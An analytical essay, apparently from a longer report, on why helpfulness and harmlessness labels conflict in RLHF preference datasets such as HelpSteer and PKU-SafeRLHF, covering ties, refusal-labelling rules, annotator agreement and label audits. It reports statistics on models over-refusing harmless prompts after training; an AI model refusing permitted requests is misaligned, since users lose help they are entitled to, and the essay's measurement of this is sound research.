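| Pairs tied on each attribute | Conflict rate if ties count as agreement | Conflict rate if ties are dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 30% | 18% | 36% |
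| 40% | 12% | 33% |
| 50% | 8% | 30% |

If about 40% of pairs tie on each attribute and ties count as agreement, helpfulness and verbosity conflict in 12% of pairs. A total of 17.94% is then plausible, since conflicts that involve only other combinations of attributes could account for the remaining six percentage points. If the researchers had dropped ties, the rate would be about 30% even with half of all pairs tied, so they probably counted ties as agreement. A 40% tie rate is also believable because HelpSteer's helpfulness scores are less spread out than HelpSteer2's, where 27% of pairs tied, and because a single model wrote all four responses to each prompt.

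An unusually strong correlation between verbosity and helpfulness within prompts could also produce a low rate. But without any ties, a rate of 17.94% would require a within-prompt correlation of at least 0.85, more than three times the pooled correlation.

Counting ties as agreement would also undermine Li and colleagues' comparison of their datasets. They take the 53.83% disagreement rate for helpfulness and harmlessness, against at most 17.94% for HelpSteer, as a sign that safety goals conflict especially strongly. If the PKU-SafeRLHF labels never tie while HelpSteer's scores often do, much of the difference comes from the rating format. Without ties, the expected rate for helpfulness and verbosity alone is 42%, much closer to 53.83%.

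In the same paper, the share of conflicting pairs used for correctness and verbosity probably does not reflect how often the two attributes conflict naturally. For training on these attributes, the researchers dropped tied pairs and kept 970, then used 582 conflicting pairs from that set in a later step. That is exactly 60%, one of the proportions they chose for their experiments.

Vu and colleagues also applied their selection method to UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than people judged the responses. Conflicts made up 29–44% of the pairs selected for its four attributes, compared with 58–80% for HelpSteer's five. Like their PKU-SafeRLHF figure, neither range describes the original dataset. Ties are rare in both sets of selected pairs because the reward model gives finely graded scores.

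The choice of attributes may explain part of the difference between the two ranges. UltraFeedback's four are instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and a better answer should usually score higher on all of them. HelpSteer's five include complexity and verbosity, and a better answer need not score higher on those.

### Descriptive and evaluative attributes

Helpfulness, correctness and coherence are *evaluative* attributes, for which a higher score is always better. Complexity and verbosity are *descriptive* attributes, which record what a response is like, and the best score depends on the request. For example, the correctness scale in the HelpSteer guidelines runs from completely wrong to completely right, while the verbosity scale runs from "succinct" to "verbose", with average length in the middle.

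The HelpSteer2 guidelines include an example of an apparent conflict between verbosity and helpfulness that requires no trade-off. The prompt contains a paragraph about a song and asks for a yes or no answer on whether the paragraph includes any religious comments.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." | 3 | 4 | 2 |

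The user wanted a one-word answer, so the one-word answer is more helpful as well as less verbose. The two attributes therefore disagree on this pair if a higher verbosity score counts as better. In an example from the original HelpSteer guidelines, the more verbose summaries of a text on blue light are more helpful. A summary with a verbosity of 1 leaves out most of the content and scores 0 for helpfulness, while two fuller summaries with a verbosity of 2 score 4.

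The examples suggest that helpfulness rises with length up to a suitable point and then falls. A correlation can miss this pattern because it measures only how well a straight line fits. For example, if responses with verbosity scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common and have average helpfulness scores of 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, the correlation is zero. If most responses were short, the correlation would be positive.

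This could also explain why verbosity's correlation with helpfulness fell between the datasets. Average verbosity was 1.53 in HelpSteer, below the midpoint of the scale, and 2.00 in HelpSteer2. If responses of about average length are usually best, the correlation would fall towards zero even if annotators judged length the same way in both datasets. Plotting average helpfulness for each verbosity score in the public data would test this. Random rating errors may also have lowered the correlation, since annotators agreed less about verbosity than about helpfulness.

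The conflict rate for a descriptive attribute also depends on which end of its scale counts as high, and that choice is arbitrary. If the scale measured brevity instead of verbosity, the expected conflict rate with helpfulness would change from 42% to 58% in HelpSteer and from 48% to 52% in HelpSteer2, even though the responses and people's opinions of them stayed the same. The direction is not arbitrary for harmlessness, because developers do not want more harmful responses.

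Some researchers nevertheless try to maximise verbosity. Li and colleagues trained models for correctness and verbosity together, and prompted a model to revise its answers to be "more correct and verbose". In the example they gave the model, the question is what dill is most commonly used for in home cooking. The revised answer begins with pickles but goes on to cover ancient Egyptian and Greek medicine. It would score higher on verbosity, but the person asking is unlikely to find the history useful.

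Vu and colleagues classify one HelpSteer pair as a genuine trade-off for similar reasons. A user asks for a list with a separate entry for each person in a story about an office. One response does this. The other merges people into groups and scores lower on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but higher on complexity and verbosity. The pair counts as a conflict, but the user loses nothing by getting the first response, because they did not ask for longer or more complex text.

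The HelpSteer researchers moved away from rewarding length. For HelpSteer2, they searched for the weighted combination of attribute scores that best identified the preferred response on RewardBench, a test of reward models. With their 70-billion-parameter model, the best combination gave verbosity a weight of −0.4 and the other four attributes positive weights. If two responses scored equally on those four, the less verbose one therefore received the higher combined score. Under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines, verbosity should usually have no direct effect on which response ranks higher, because both short and long responses can be good. Annotators were to count irrelevant detail against coherence and missing information against correctness.

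Another option is to redefine verbosity as an evaluative attribute. In a human study using HelpSteer2, *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) defines it as how appropriate the length and level of detail are, so the one-word "No" would score well. But the definition also penalises answers that are "too short to be unhelpful", presumably meaning so short that they are unhelpful, which makes the verbosity score partly a measure of helpfulness. Conflicts should be less common than under HelpSteer's definition, and the two rates would not be comparable even though the attribute has the same name.

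Length can still involve a real trade-off when a user has a reason to want a particular length. For example, a user who wants a medication's side effects in one sentence may have to choose between brevity and completeness. HelpSteer's verbosity score cannot be used to identify such cases, because it measures an answer's length relative to what the user would expect, not whether a better answer of the same length was possible.

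## How much of the disagreement comes from the labelling instructions?

When one response refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, the labelling instructions can determine whether the helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree. If annotators may count a refusal as helpful, the refusal can win on both. If helpfulness means doing what the user asked, the compliant response wins on helpfulness and the refusal wins on harmlessness. The size of this effect is uncertain because the available comparisons do not have the same annotators judge the same pairs under both definitions.

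### How annotators score a refusal

For the full PKU-SafeRLHF release, Ji and colleagues told annotators to compare helpfulness on three criteria, in this order:

- Accuracy means understanding the question and answering it correctly. If neither response does so, the annotator marks the pair as invalid.
- Information means relevant detail without padding. If two responses contain the same information, the shorter one is better.
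- Instruction following means answering the question that the user actually asked, in the format they wanted.

The criteria don't mention refusals, so annotators had to work out from examples how to treat them. In one example, both responses refuse to help a user hurt people with a dangerous chemical. One response is a short sentence, while the other explains the risks and what to do after an accident. Ji and colleagues count the longer refusal as more helpful because it is more informative. They must also regard both refusals as acceptable answers, since otherwise the pair would be invalid.

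In another example, both responses comply with a request for help stealing company secrets. Ji and colleagues treat them as equally correct and prefer the shorter one. A correct answer to a dangerous request can therefore be either a refusal or instructions. None of the four worked examples for helpfulness shows which an annotator should prefer when one response refuses and the other gives instructions.

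Two other passages in the guidelines conflict. One concerns a user who asks how to capture a Florida panther. Response A describes using tranquillisers, while response B warns of the legal consequences of capturing an endangered species and suggests supporting conservation. Ji and colleagues treat the warning as the correct answer. Since accuracy comes first, B should be labelled both more helpful and more harmless.

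In the other passage, a user asks how to make a bomb. Ji and colleagues say that a fully accurate answer is perfect on correctness, information and instruction following, and that safety falls as those three qualities rise. An annotator who followed this passage would label the compliant answer more helpful and a refusal safer.

The panther example is not a clear precedent for other refusals. It belongs to a list of questions that annotators should check by searching, and the warning counts as correct because its facts about the animal's range and protected status are right. A refusal that contains no facts might not count as correct.

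*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies a similar approach to models that take images as well as text, but its labelling instructions leave less room for interpretation. The labeller must ignore safety when scoring helpfulness and give a bare refusal zero. Almost any relevant answer to a dangerous request therefore scores higher on helpfulness than a bare refusal, so the helpfulness and harmlessness labels should disagree on nearly every such pair.

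Other parts of the PKU-SafeRLHF procedure could produce consistent patterns in the labels. Ji and colleagues told annotators that safety often conflicts with the other qualities, especially for unsafe requests, which may have led some annotators to expect conflicts in close cases. Annotators also saw GPT-4's analysis of the responses. If GPT-4 consistently applied an unclear rule in one way, that interpretation could have spread through much of the dataset.

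### Two annotated pairs

Ji and colleagues print two annotated pairs from the dataset, one about bribery and one about hacking. The last row below is a prediction, and the other rows come from their annotations.

| | Bribery pair | Hacking pair |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Help bribing an official without getting caught | Help stealing government secrets |
| Response A | Complies (unsafe, moderate harm) | Complies at greater length (unsafe, severe harm) |
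| Response B | Warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer (safe) | Complies more briefly (unsafe, severe harm) |
| More helpful | B | A |
| Safer | B | B |
| Do the labels conflict? | No | Yes |
| Would they conflict if helpfulness meant compliance? | Probably | Yes |

In the bribery pair, the response that declines to help is labelled both more helpful and more harmless. The serial-killer example from Dai and colleagues has the same structure, but there the compliant response was labelled more helpful. The same research group therefore published opposite helpfulness labels for two similar choices.

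A different reading of "helpful" could explain this, but so could the quality of the responses. The lawyer suggestion gives the user a legal way to deal with the lawsuit behind the request. The compliant answer includes advice that would probably create evidence, although the user wanted to leave none. An annotator could have rejected the compliant answer as inaccurate without considering safety.

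The helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree on the hacking pair even though neither response refuses. Both responses are unsafe, with the same severity level and the same two harm categories. A harmlessness label marks the safer response in a pair, which may still be unsafe. Training with DPO on this harmlessness label alone would make one set of criminal instructions more probable relative to the other. A developer would need the safety meta-labels to detect the problem.

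This conflict would remain under either definition of helpfulness, because both responses do what the user asked. Extra detail makes a dangerous answer more useful to the user and usually more dangerous to others. The labelling form also contributes, because annotators must choose a safer response even when both have the same severity level, unless they are nearly identical. If annotators could mark two responses as equally unsafe, some pairs like this one would become ties.

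### How far the instructions could change the conflict rate

The definition of helpfulness should matter most in pairs with exactly one unsafe response. With s₁ and c₁ again standing for their share and their conflict rate:

change in overall conflict rate = s₁ × change in c₁

As an invented example, suppose that 40% of pairs have one unsafe response. If annotators can count refusals as helpful, the unsafe response might win on helpfulness in 30% of those pairs. If helpfulness means compliance, it might win in 90%. The overall conflict rate would then be 0.4 × 60 = 24 percentage points higher, although the responses are the same. Through these pairs, changing the definition can change the overall rate by at most s₁, the share of pairs with one unsafe response, which anyone could calculate from the dataset's safety meta-labels.

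The definition could also affect some pairs in which both responses are safe, such as when one answers an innocent question and the other refuses it unnecessarily. It should have little effect when both responses are unsafe, since unsafe responses usually do what the user asked.

The guidelines described above cannot directly explain Li and colleagues' 53.83%, because that figure comes from the separate 10K set. The guidelines may help explain Bhandari and colleagues' observation that the more helpful responses in the full release were mostly benign.

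### An audit of two ways to derive a label

Changing how a labeller applies the same rules can also change the result. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) compared two ways of labelling the same 443 pairs. Both used the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the same eight rules about when to answer and when to refuse.

In the rule-based method, the model only answered narrow questions. For example, it recorded whether a prompt concerned a sensitive topic, whether it asked for a method, and whether a response was mainly a refusal. A program then applied the rules and gave each response one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

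1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

The response with the better verdict became the preferred one. In the judge method, the model read the rules in plain English and chose a verdict for each response itself. The program then ranked the verdicts in the same order.

| Which verdict won | Pairs under judge labels | Pairs under rule-based labels |
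|---|---|---|
| Helpful compliance over a justified refusal | 295 | 0 |
| Helpful compliance over an unjustified refusal | 124 | 357 |
| Helpful compliance over partial compliance | 11 | 0 |
| A justified refusal over harmful compliance | 8 | 84 |
| Other combinations | 5 | 2 |

The judge labels ranked helpful compliance above a justified refusal in 67% of pairs, while the rule-based labels never did. Under the rules, compliance can count as helpful only when the topic is harmless, or when a sensitive request has an educational, historical or fictional purpose and does not ask for a method. A refusal is justified only when neither condition holds. The program uses one reading of the prompt for both responses, so it can never give both verdicts in the same pair. The judge assessed each response separately and could decide that answering and refusing were both acceptable.

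Most of this difference is in how the methods described the refusal, because they usually preferred the same response. They did so in 350 pairs and preferred opposite responses in 93, or 21%. Most of those 93 probably come from the 84 pairs in which the rules preferred a refusal to harmful compliance, since the judge preferred a justified refusal in only 11 pairs.

The judge is not necessarily wrong in those cases, because the rules count any informative answer to a request for a method on a sensitive topic as harmful, even when the answer offers a safe alternative. In the bribery pair, if the labeller treats response B as mainly a refusal, B receives the second-best verdict and wins. If the labeller treats it as mainly useful advice, B receives the worst verdict and ties with the instructions for bribery.

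The reversals are unlikely to be random error, because Lyu and Rahmani ran the model at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly repeatable. Instead, about a fifth of preferences seem to depend systematically on how the labeller applied the rules.

Much depends on how the labeller interprets the request, and people often disagree about that too. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's answers with those of six human raters. The model labelled 73 of 182 prompts as requesting step-by-step instructions, while the raters' most common answer was yes for only 30. This answer can determine whether a refusal counts as justified. The raters agreed moderately with each other on this question (Fleiss' kappa 0.45) and less on whether a prompt had an educational or research purpose (0.30).

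The labelling method also affected training. Lyu and Rahmani used DPO to train the same model on each set of labels and tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. It refused 45.6% of them after training on the judge labels and 40.5% after training on the rule-based labels. On 655 toxic prompts, it refused about 85% in both cases. The higher refusal rate on harmless prompts after training on the judge labels is surprising, because helpful compliance was the preferred response in 430 pairs under those labels, compared with 357 under the rule-based labels. Counting how often the labels favour compliance was therefore not enough to predict which model would refuse more.

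The 21% reversal rate is not a good estimate for PKU-SafeRLHF, because Lyu and Rahmani's labels record one overall preference instead of separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their pairs are also unusual. The researchers generated responses using three instructions, one of which was to refuse anything touching a sensitive area, and kept only pairs for which both methods gave a clear preference.

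### Safety labels also depend on a policy

Harmlessness labels also require a definition. Ji and colleagues' guidelines give a list of swear words as an example of an unsafe response, even though the user asked for profane words. Under that policy, a refusal would be safer, but the list would better answer the request. If the policy permitted profanity, both responses would be safe and there might be no conflict.

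*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) examined how such differences affect existing datasets. In its system, one language model argues that a response is unsafe and another defends it, both citing written safety policies, before a judge model gives a verdict. The researchers reviewed cases where the verdict differed from the dataset's label and changed the label only when all three human auditors agreed with the system's reasoning.

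They attribute the changes in their sample of 180 PKU-SafeRLHF examples to a difference in policy, and say the changes "were not random noise". The original annotators asked whether a response removed the risk in the request, whereas the question in the audit was whether the response could make harm easier. The disputed cases mainly involved factual material, neutral in tone, that could be misused.

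The audit may have changed few PKU-SafeRLHF labels. The accuracy of ShieldGemma 9B, a safety classifier, fell from 47% to 44% on these examples after the audit, which means at least four labels changed, allowing for rounding. In BeaverTails, the audit changed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%).

The policy explanation is plausible, but the audit did not test it directly. That would require annotators to relabel the same responses under the original policy, to see whether the original labels returned. Suleymanov and colleagues also call changed labels across their datasets "label noise", a term that does not separate mistakes from policy differences. Some changes do look like corrections of mistakes. For example, one BeaverTails label marked a description of foxglove as unsafe, although the response only mentioned the plant's medical use and warned that it can be toxic. The auditors also judged the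 system's reasoning rather than labelling from scratch, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

These safety meta-labels apply to single responses, but changing one can make the helpfulness and harmlessness labels for a pair of responses conflict. Suppose two answers about a poisonous plant are both safe under the original policy, and annotators consider the more detailed one more helpful and safer because it includes warnings. A stricter policy might make the detailed answer unsafe. If safe responses must rank above unsafe ones, the brief answer then becomes the safer one, and the labels conflict even though the helpfulness label hasn't changed.

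### Do the instructions create the tension or reveal it?

If a pair's labels conflict under one definition of helpfulness but not under another, the conflict is hard to explain as noise or a trade-off. Random errors should not depend consistently on the definition. A trade-off depends on which responses are available, and rewriting the guidelines does not change those. By this argument, a conflict in a pair like the bribery example would be a systematic effect of the labelling instructions. A developer could remove many such conflicts by changing one sentence in the guidelines, without making any model safer or more useful.

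The counterargument is that defining helpfulness as compliance reflects a conflict users really face. Someone who asks for help with a crime wants an answer, and calling a refusal more helpful removes the conflict from the labels without giving them that answer. Legitimate users can face the same problem. A wildlife biologist with a permit to capture a panther would learn little from a warning that capturing panthers is illegal.

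The disagreement is largely about whether helpfulness means fulfilling the request or serving the user's wider interests. This matters most when fulfilling the request could also hurt the user. In the bribery pair, advice to see a lawyer may serve the user better than advice that could lead to prison. When a crime would benefit the user and harm only other people, it is harder to argue that a refusal serves the user's interests, and the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness is more likely to be real.

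Defining helpfulness as compliance keeps the two judgements separate, so the labels show when a safer response is less useful to the user. If annotators rate a refusal as more helpful because it is safe, they count safety in both labels. The labels will then agree more often, but that agreement is weak evidence that the two goals are compatible.

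## How consistent are the annotators?

Two annotators who compare the same pair of responses often choose differently. Dai and colleagues report that their annotators agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels, where chance would give 50%. Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets, but mostly for labels that had already been checked and corrected. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets and found weak agreement in both. One was HelpSteer2, including the labels its makers had filtered out. The other was MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI in which four people compare each pair.

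| Data | Annotators | Labels per item | Judgement | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 70 crowdworkers | Not stated | Helpfulness | Percent agreement | 69.00% |
| Safe RLHF | 70 crowdworkers | Not stated | Safety | Percent agreement | 66.53% |
| Safe RLHF | Crowdworkers | Not stated | One overall preference | Percent agreement | 61.65% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, full release | GPT-4, 28 crowdworkers, inspectors, project manager, researchers | Not stated | Not specified | Percent agreement | 82.3–88.2% |
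| MultiPref | 189 crowdworkers | 4 | Overall preference | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | About 1,000 crowdworkers | 3–5 | Preference calculated from helpfulness scores | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, released labels | The same crowdworkers | 3 kept | Helpfulness score | Weighted kappa | 0.791 |

Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa are on different scales. If each response in a pair is equally likely to win, the three Safe RLHF percentages correspond to kappas of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23.

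### Separate labels and a single overall preference

As an experiment, Dai and colleagues asked annotators for one overall preference per pair, using the responses from their first round of data collection and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Agreement was lower than when annotators judged helpfulness or harmlessness separately.

The obvious explanation is that annotators weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently. Two annotators can agree that a refusal is safer and a compliant answer is more helpful, but choose different responses overall because one cares more about safety.

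But agreement could fall even if every annotator gave the two goals the same weight. When one response is more helpful and the other is safer, the two advantages partly cancel, so the overall choice is close and small errors of judgement decide it more often. A variant of the formula that links correlations to conflict rates gives the size of this effect:

ρ = (ρₕ + ρₛ + 2r) / (2 + 2r)

expected agreement = 1 − arccos(ρ) / π

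Here ρₕ is the correlation between two annotators' views of how much more helpful one response is than the other, and ρₛ is the same correlation for safety. The observed agreement rates imply that ρₕ is 0.56 and ρₛ is 0.50. The correlation between the helpfulness and safety differences is r. The formula assumes that this correlation comes from the responses and not from annotators' habits.

| r | Conflict rate | Expected agreement on an overall preference |
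|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 68% |
| −0.12 | 54% | 65% |
| −0.27 | 59% | 62% |

At the conflict rate of 53.83% that Li and colleagues found, close calls alone would lower agreement to about 65%. A conflict rate of 59% would account for the whole drop, even if the annotators' weights did not differ. Asking the same annotators again would separate the two explanations, because people with different weights would repeat their choices, while people making close calls would often change them. The gap is only five to seven percentage points, and Dai and colleagues give no margin of error.

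The researchers' inspections showed the same pattern. They checked at least 10% of each batch, and their average approval rate was at least 90% for separate labels but below 80% for overall preferences. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because 90% was also the minimum approval rate for accepting a batch.

An approval rate of 90% is hard to reconcile with agreement of 69%. If two annotators each match the researchers' answers on 90% of pairs and make their errors independently, they should agree with each other on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Perhaps the researchers approved any defensible label, including either choice in a close call. A high approval rate would then mean that few labels were clearly wrong, but two annotators could still disagree on the close calls.

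Poor recruitment probably did not cause the low agreement. Dai and colleagues kept only the 70 of about 200 candidates who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. However, early consultations showed that crowdworkers could struggle to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so the researchers wrote a guide to the difference. If only some annotators still let safety influence their helpfulness labels, that alone would have caused disagreement about helpfulness.

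### Why agreement is higher in PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji and colleagues compared the judgements of GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality inspectors, the project manager and the researchers. Agreement was lowest between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers (82.3%) and highest between the project manager and the researchers (88.2%). Unlike the Safe RLHF percentages, none of these figures measures agreement between one crowdworker and another.

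The annotators also did not judge independently. Ji and colleagues had seen large inconsistencies in purely human labels even after extensive training, so they showed annotators GPT-4's analysis and the label it recommended. GPT-4 then checked 20% of the finished labels, and a batch went back for relabelling if fewer than 80% passed. Human inspectors checked another 10% and the researchers 5–10%, both with a threshold of 85%. A crowdworker who disagreed with GPT-4 therefore had to reject its suggestion and risk having the batch returned. Agreement under those conditions is poor evidence of what the crowdworker would have chosen alone.

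Annotators could also withdraw pairs that depended on personal taste, needed expert knowledge or contained nearly identical responses. People probably disagree most about such pairs, so the agreement rate is higher without them.

Ji and colleagues don't specify whether the percentages describe safety meta-labels, preferences or both. The difference could matter a lot, because two people can usually agree more easily that bomb-making instructions are unsafe than on which of two sets of instructions is worse.

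### HelpSteer2 before and after filtering

The HelpSteer2 and MultiPref figures use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between annotators) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Wang and colleagues report this statistic for HelpSteer2 at three stages:

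| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Released data | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of the increase probably reflects better ratings, because Wang and colleagues clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases. But they also removed ratings that disagreed. If the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more people rated the response, and the researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other. They then dropped the roughly 10% of samples in which those three still differed by more than two points. In total, they and their contractor excluded about half of all annotations.

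Suppose five people score a response 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4. Keeping only the three closest scores leaves 3, 4 and 4, which looks like strong agreement even though two of the five thought the response was poor. This filtering improves the data if those two made mistakes, but hides a real difference of opinion if they had good reasons for their scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences come from subjectivity or personal preference.

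Filtering does not explain the whole gap between their 0.791 and the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues report. Zhang and colleagues derived each preference by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's, and the difference between two imprecise scores is often less reliable than either score. This may be why their kappa is even lower than the 0.465 for single scores at the start of collection. Agreement on preferences is more relevant to conflict rates than agreement on single scores.

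The low kappas for coherence have another likely cause: nearly all the responses are coherent, which leaves little real variation to agree about.

### Pairs on which annotators strongly disagree

Weak agreement can come from many small differences or from fewer large ones. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. At least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. MultiPref's divergence rate may be higher partly because it had more annotators per pair, and so more chances for disagreement.

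The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
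| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they categorised only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Responses may differ in length just as often when annotators agree. The categories also describe the responses, not the annotators' reasons. If one response is longer but an annotator sees no important difference, they may pick at random, and any resulting disagreement would be categorised as one about verbosity.

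The safety categories matter most for data like PKU-SafeRLHF, but they are common only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In MultiPref, both responses refuse in 20% of diverging pairs, while one refuses and the other complies in 5%. In one example, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One response says that all people can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologises and says the assumption is wrong. Annotators who agree that a model should not accept the premise can still disagree about how it should say so.

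### Slips, thresholds and values

Kraus and Kroll use the word "signal" for disagreement that arises because a task draws on people's beliefs, and argue that researchers should preserve and study it. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide the causes of disagreement about safety labels into mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policies and differences in values. For preference pairs, the useful distinction is how each cause affects repeated labels and comparisons:

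| Cause | Example | Same annotator labels again | Effect on which response is labelled safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Misreading a response | The label often changes | Can reverse it |
| Different threshold | Two people see the same risk, but only one calls it unsafe | The label usually stays the same | None, if both rank the risks in the same order |
| Different values | One person worries more about privacy, another about offensive language | The label usually stays the same | Can reverse it |

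Annotators can also make the same mistake consistently. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of annotators who judge the user's request along with the response, even though the instructions ask only about the response.

For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, by rating how harmful each one was on a four-point scale. At least two people independently rated each of 225 prompts, which gave 945 pairs of ratings. Both annotators chose "completely harmful" in 23.9% of these pairs and "completely safe" in 15.6%, and those who disagreed were usually one step apart. This suggests that many disagreements come from different thresholds for harm, though small random errors would produce the same pattern.

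A one-step difference in rating changes a yes-or-no label if it crosses the middle of the scale. Of the relabelled prompts, 27.5% received a different yes-or-no label. These labels describe prompts, not responses, so the rate does not apply to harmlessness labels on pairs of responses.

Annotators' thresholds for calling a response unsafe also matter less when they compare two responses. Two annotators who rank risks in the same order will choose the same response as safer, even if their thresholds differ. If the 66.53% agreement on safety labels in Safe RLHF refers to comparisons, different thresholds cannot explain why it is so low. They could help explain the lower agreement on overall preferences, because an annotator who considers both responses safe enough can choose the more helpful one, while a stricter annotator rejects it as unsafe.

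Lasting differences in values are easiest to see when disagreement follows a pattern across people. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites DICES, a dataset of human safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted disagreement. Random slips would not produce this pattern. The paper also found that experts disagreed about the safety of AI responses on mental health, and it attributes this to their different professional frameworks and norms. More training would probably not remove that kind of disagreement.

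Oesterling and colleagues look for such patterns without asking anyone to label twice. They list 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, and record which ones appear in each text. A simple model learns which concepts lead a particular annotator to answer "unsafe". If fixed rules predict someone's labels well, those labels cannot be mostly random. The models predicted over 80% of the labels given by language models acting as annotators, which are probably more consistent than people. When they applied the method to DICES, they also found that demographic groups prioritised different safety concerns. The method can't always separate an ambiguous policy from a difference in values, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

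### Inverted labels and pairs with two unsafe responses

Some researchers have audited the labels instead of comparing annotators. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the responses labelled "safer" to be unsafe. The paper calls the safety labels "effectively inverted".

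Their own figures do not support that description. A label is inverted only if the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and GPT-4o-mini rated just 2.1% of the rejected responses as safe. Combining these percentages with the number of pairs that passed the filter gives the full breakdown:

| GPT-4o-mini's verdicts | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
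| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only about 0.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs look inverted. In most of the others, as in the hacking pair, both responses are unsafe, and the label may correctly identify the less dangerous one.

The 1.8% for HH-RLHF is not an error rate either, because the sample appears to include helpfulness labels, and an unsafe response can be the more helpful one. In Kumar and colleagues' example, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one declines to give it.

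Kumar and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 200 other responses that two of them had labelled by hand. It agreed with the human labels on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had called an unsafe response safe. Such errors could make a pair of unsafe responses look inverted, so the true share of inverted pairs may be lower than 0.3%.

The 82.2% may not describe PKU-SafeRLHF as a whole. The audited pairs are about a quarter of the 166,800 in the full release, and GPT-4o-mini rated 90% of their responses unsafe. In the data Ji and colleagues used to test safety classifiers, only about half the responses were unsafe. That share follows from their results for OpenAI's moderation tool, which caught 5% of the unsafe responses, wrongly flagged 0.2% of the safe ones and was right 53% of the time overall. The two sets of responses may differ, or GPT-4o-mini may have applied a stricter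 standard than the original annotators.

An earlier audit found a similar problem in HH-RLHF by hand. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as the more harmless of two, a tenth of the total. They sorted them into three groups:

- In 11.8%, the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
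- In 44.5%, the model was harmless only because it failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
- In 43.7%, the chosen conversation was itself harmful, and Chehbouni and colleagues say crowdworkers chose it only because the alternative was worse.

These categories describe the chosen conversations, so they do not show how often labels are inverted. Labeling a nonsensical reply as more harmless can be correct if the alternative is dangerous, even though no developer would want a model to imitate that reply. The crowdworkers worked without a definition of harm, and their prompts covered topics as different as violent crime and alphabet soup.

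The 43.7% is far above the 6.6% of chosen HH-RLHF responses that GPT-4o-mini rated unsafe, mainly because the audits cover different data. The harmlessness part makes up about 27% of HH-RLHF, so if all the harmful choices were in that part, they would account for about 12% of the whole dataset. Some of the remaining difference could arise because GPT-4o-mini tends to miss unsafe responses and because Kumar and colleagues used only conversations with a single exchange.

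## How much disagreement would random labelling errors produce on their own?

Random errors alone could make the helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree on about 32% of pairs, even if the more helpful response were always the safer one. This estimate comes from a simple model based on how often the annotators for *Safe RLHF* agreed with one another. The same model implies that the real conflict rate in PKU-SafeRLHF-10K is higher than the measured 53.83%, because random errors hide more real conflicts than they create false ones. But the model assumes that errors in the two labels are independent, which is doubtful when the same person gives both.

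### From agreement to a real conflict rate

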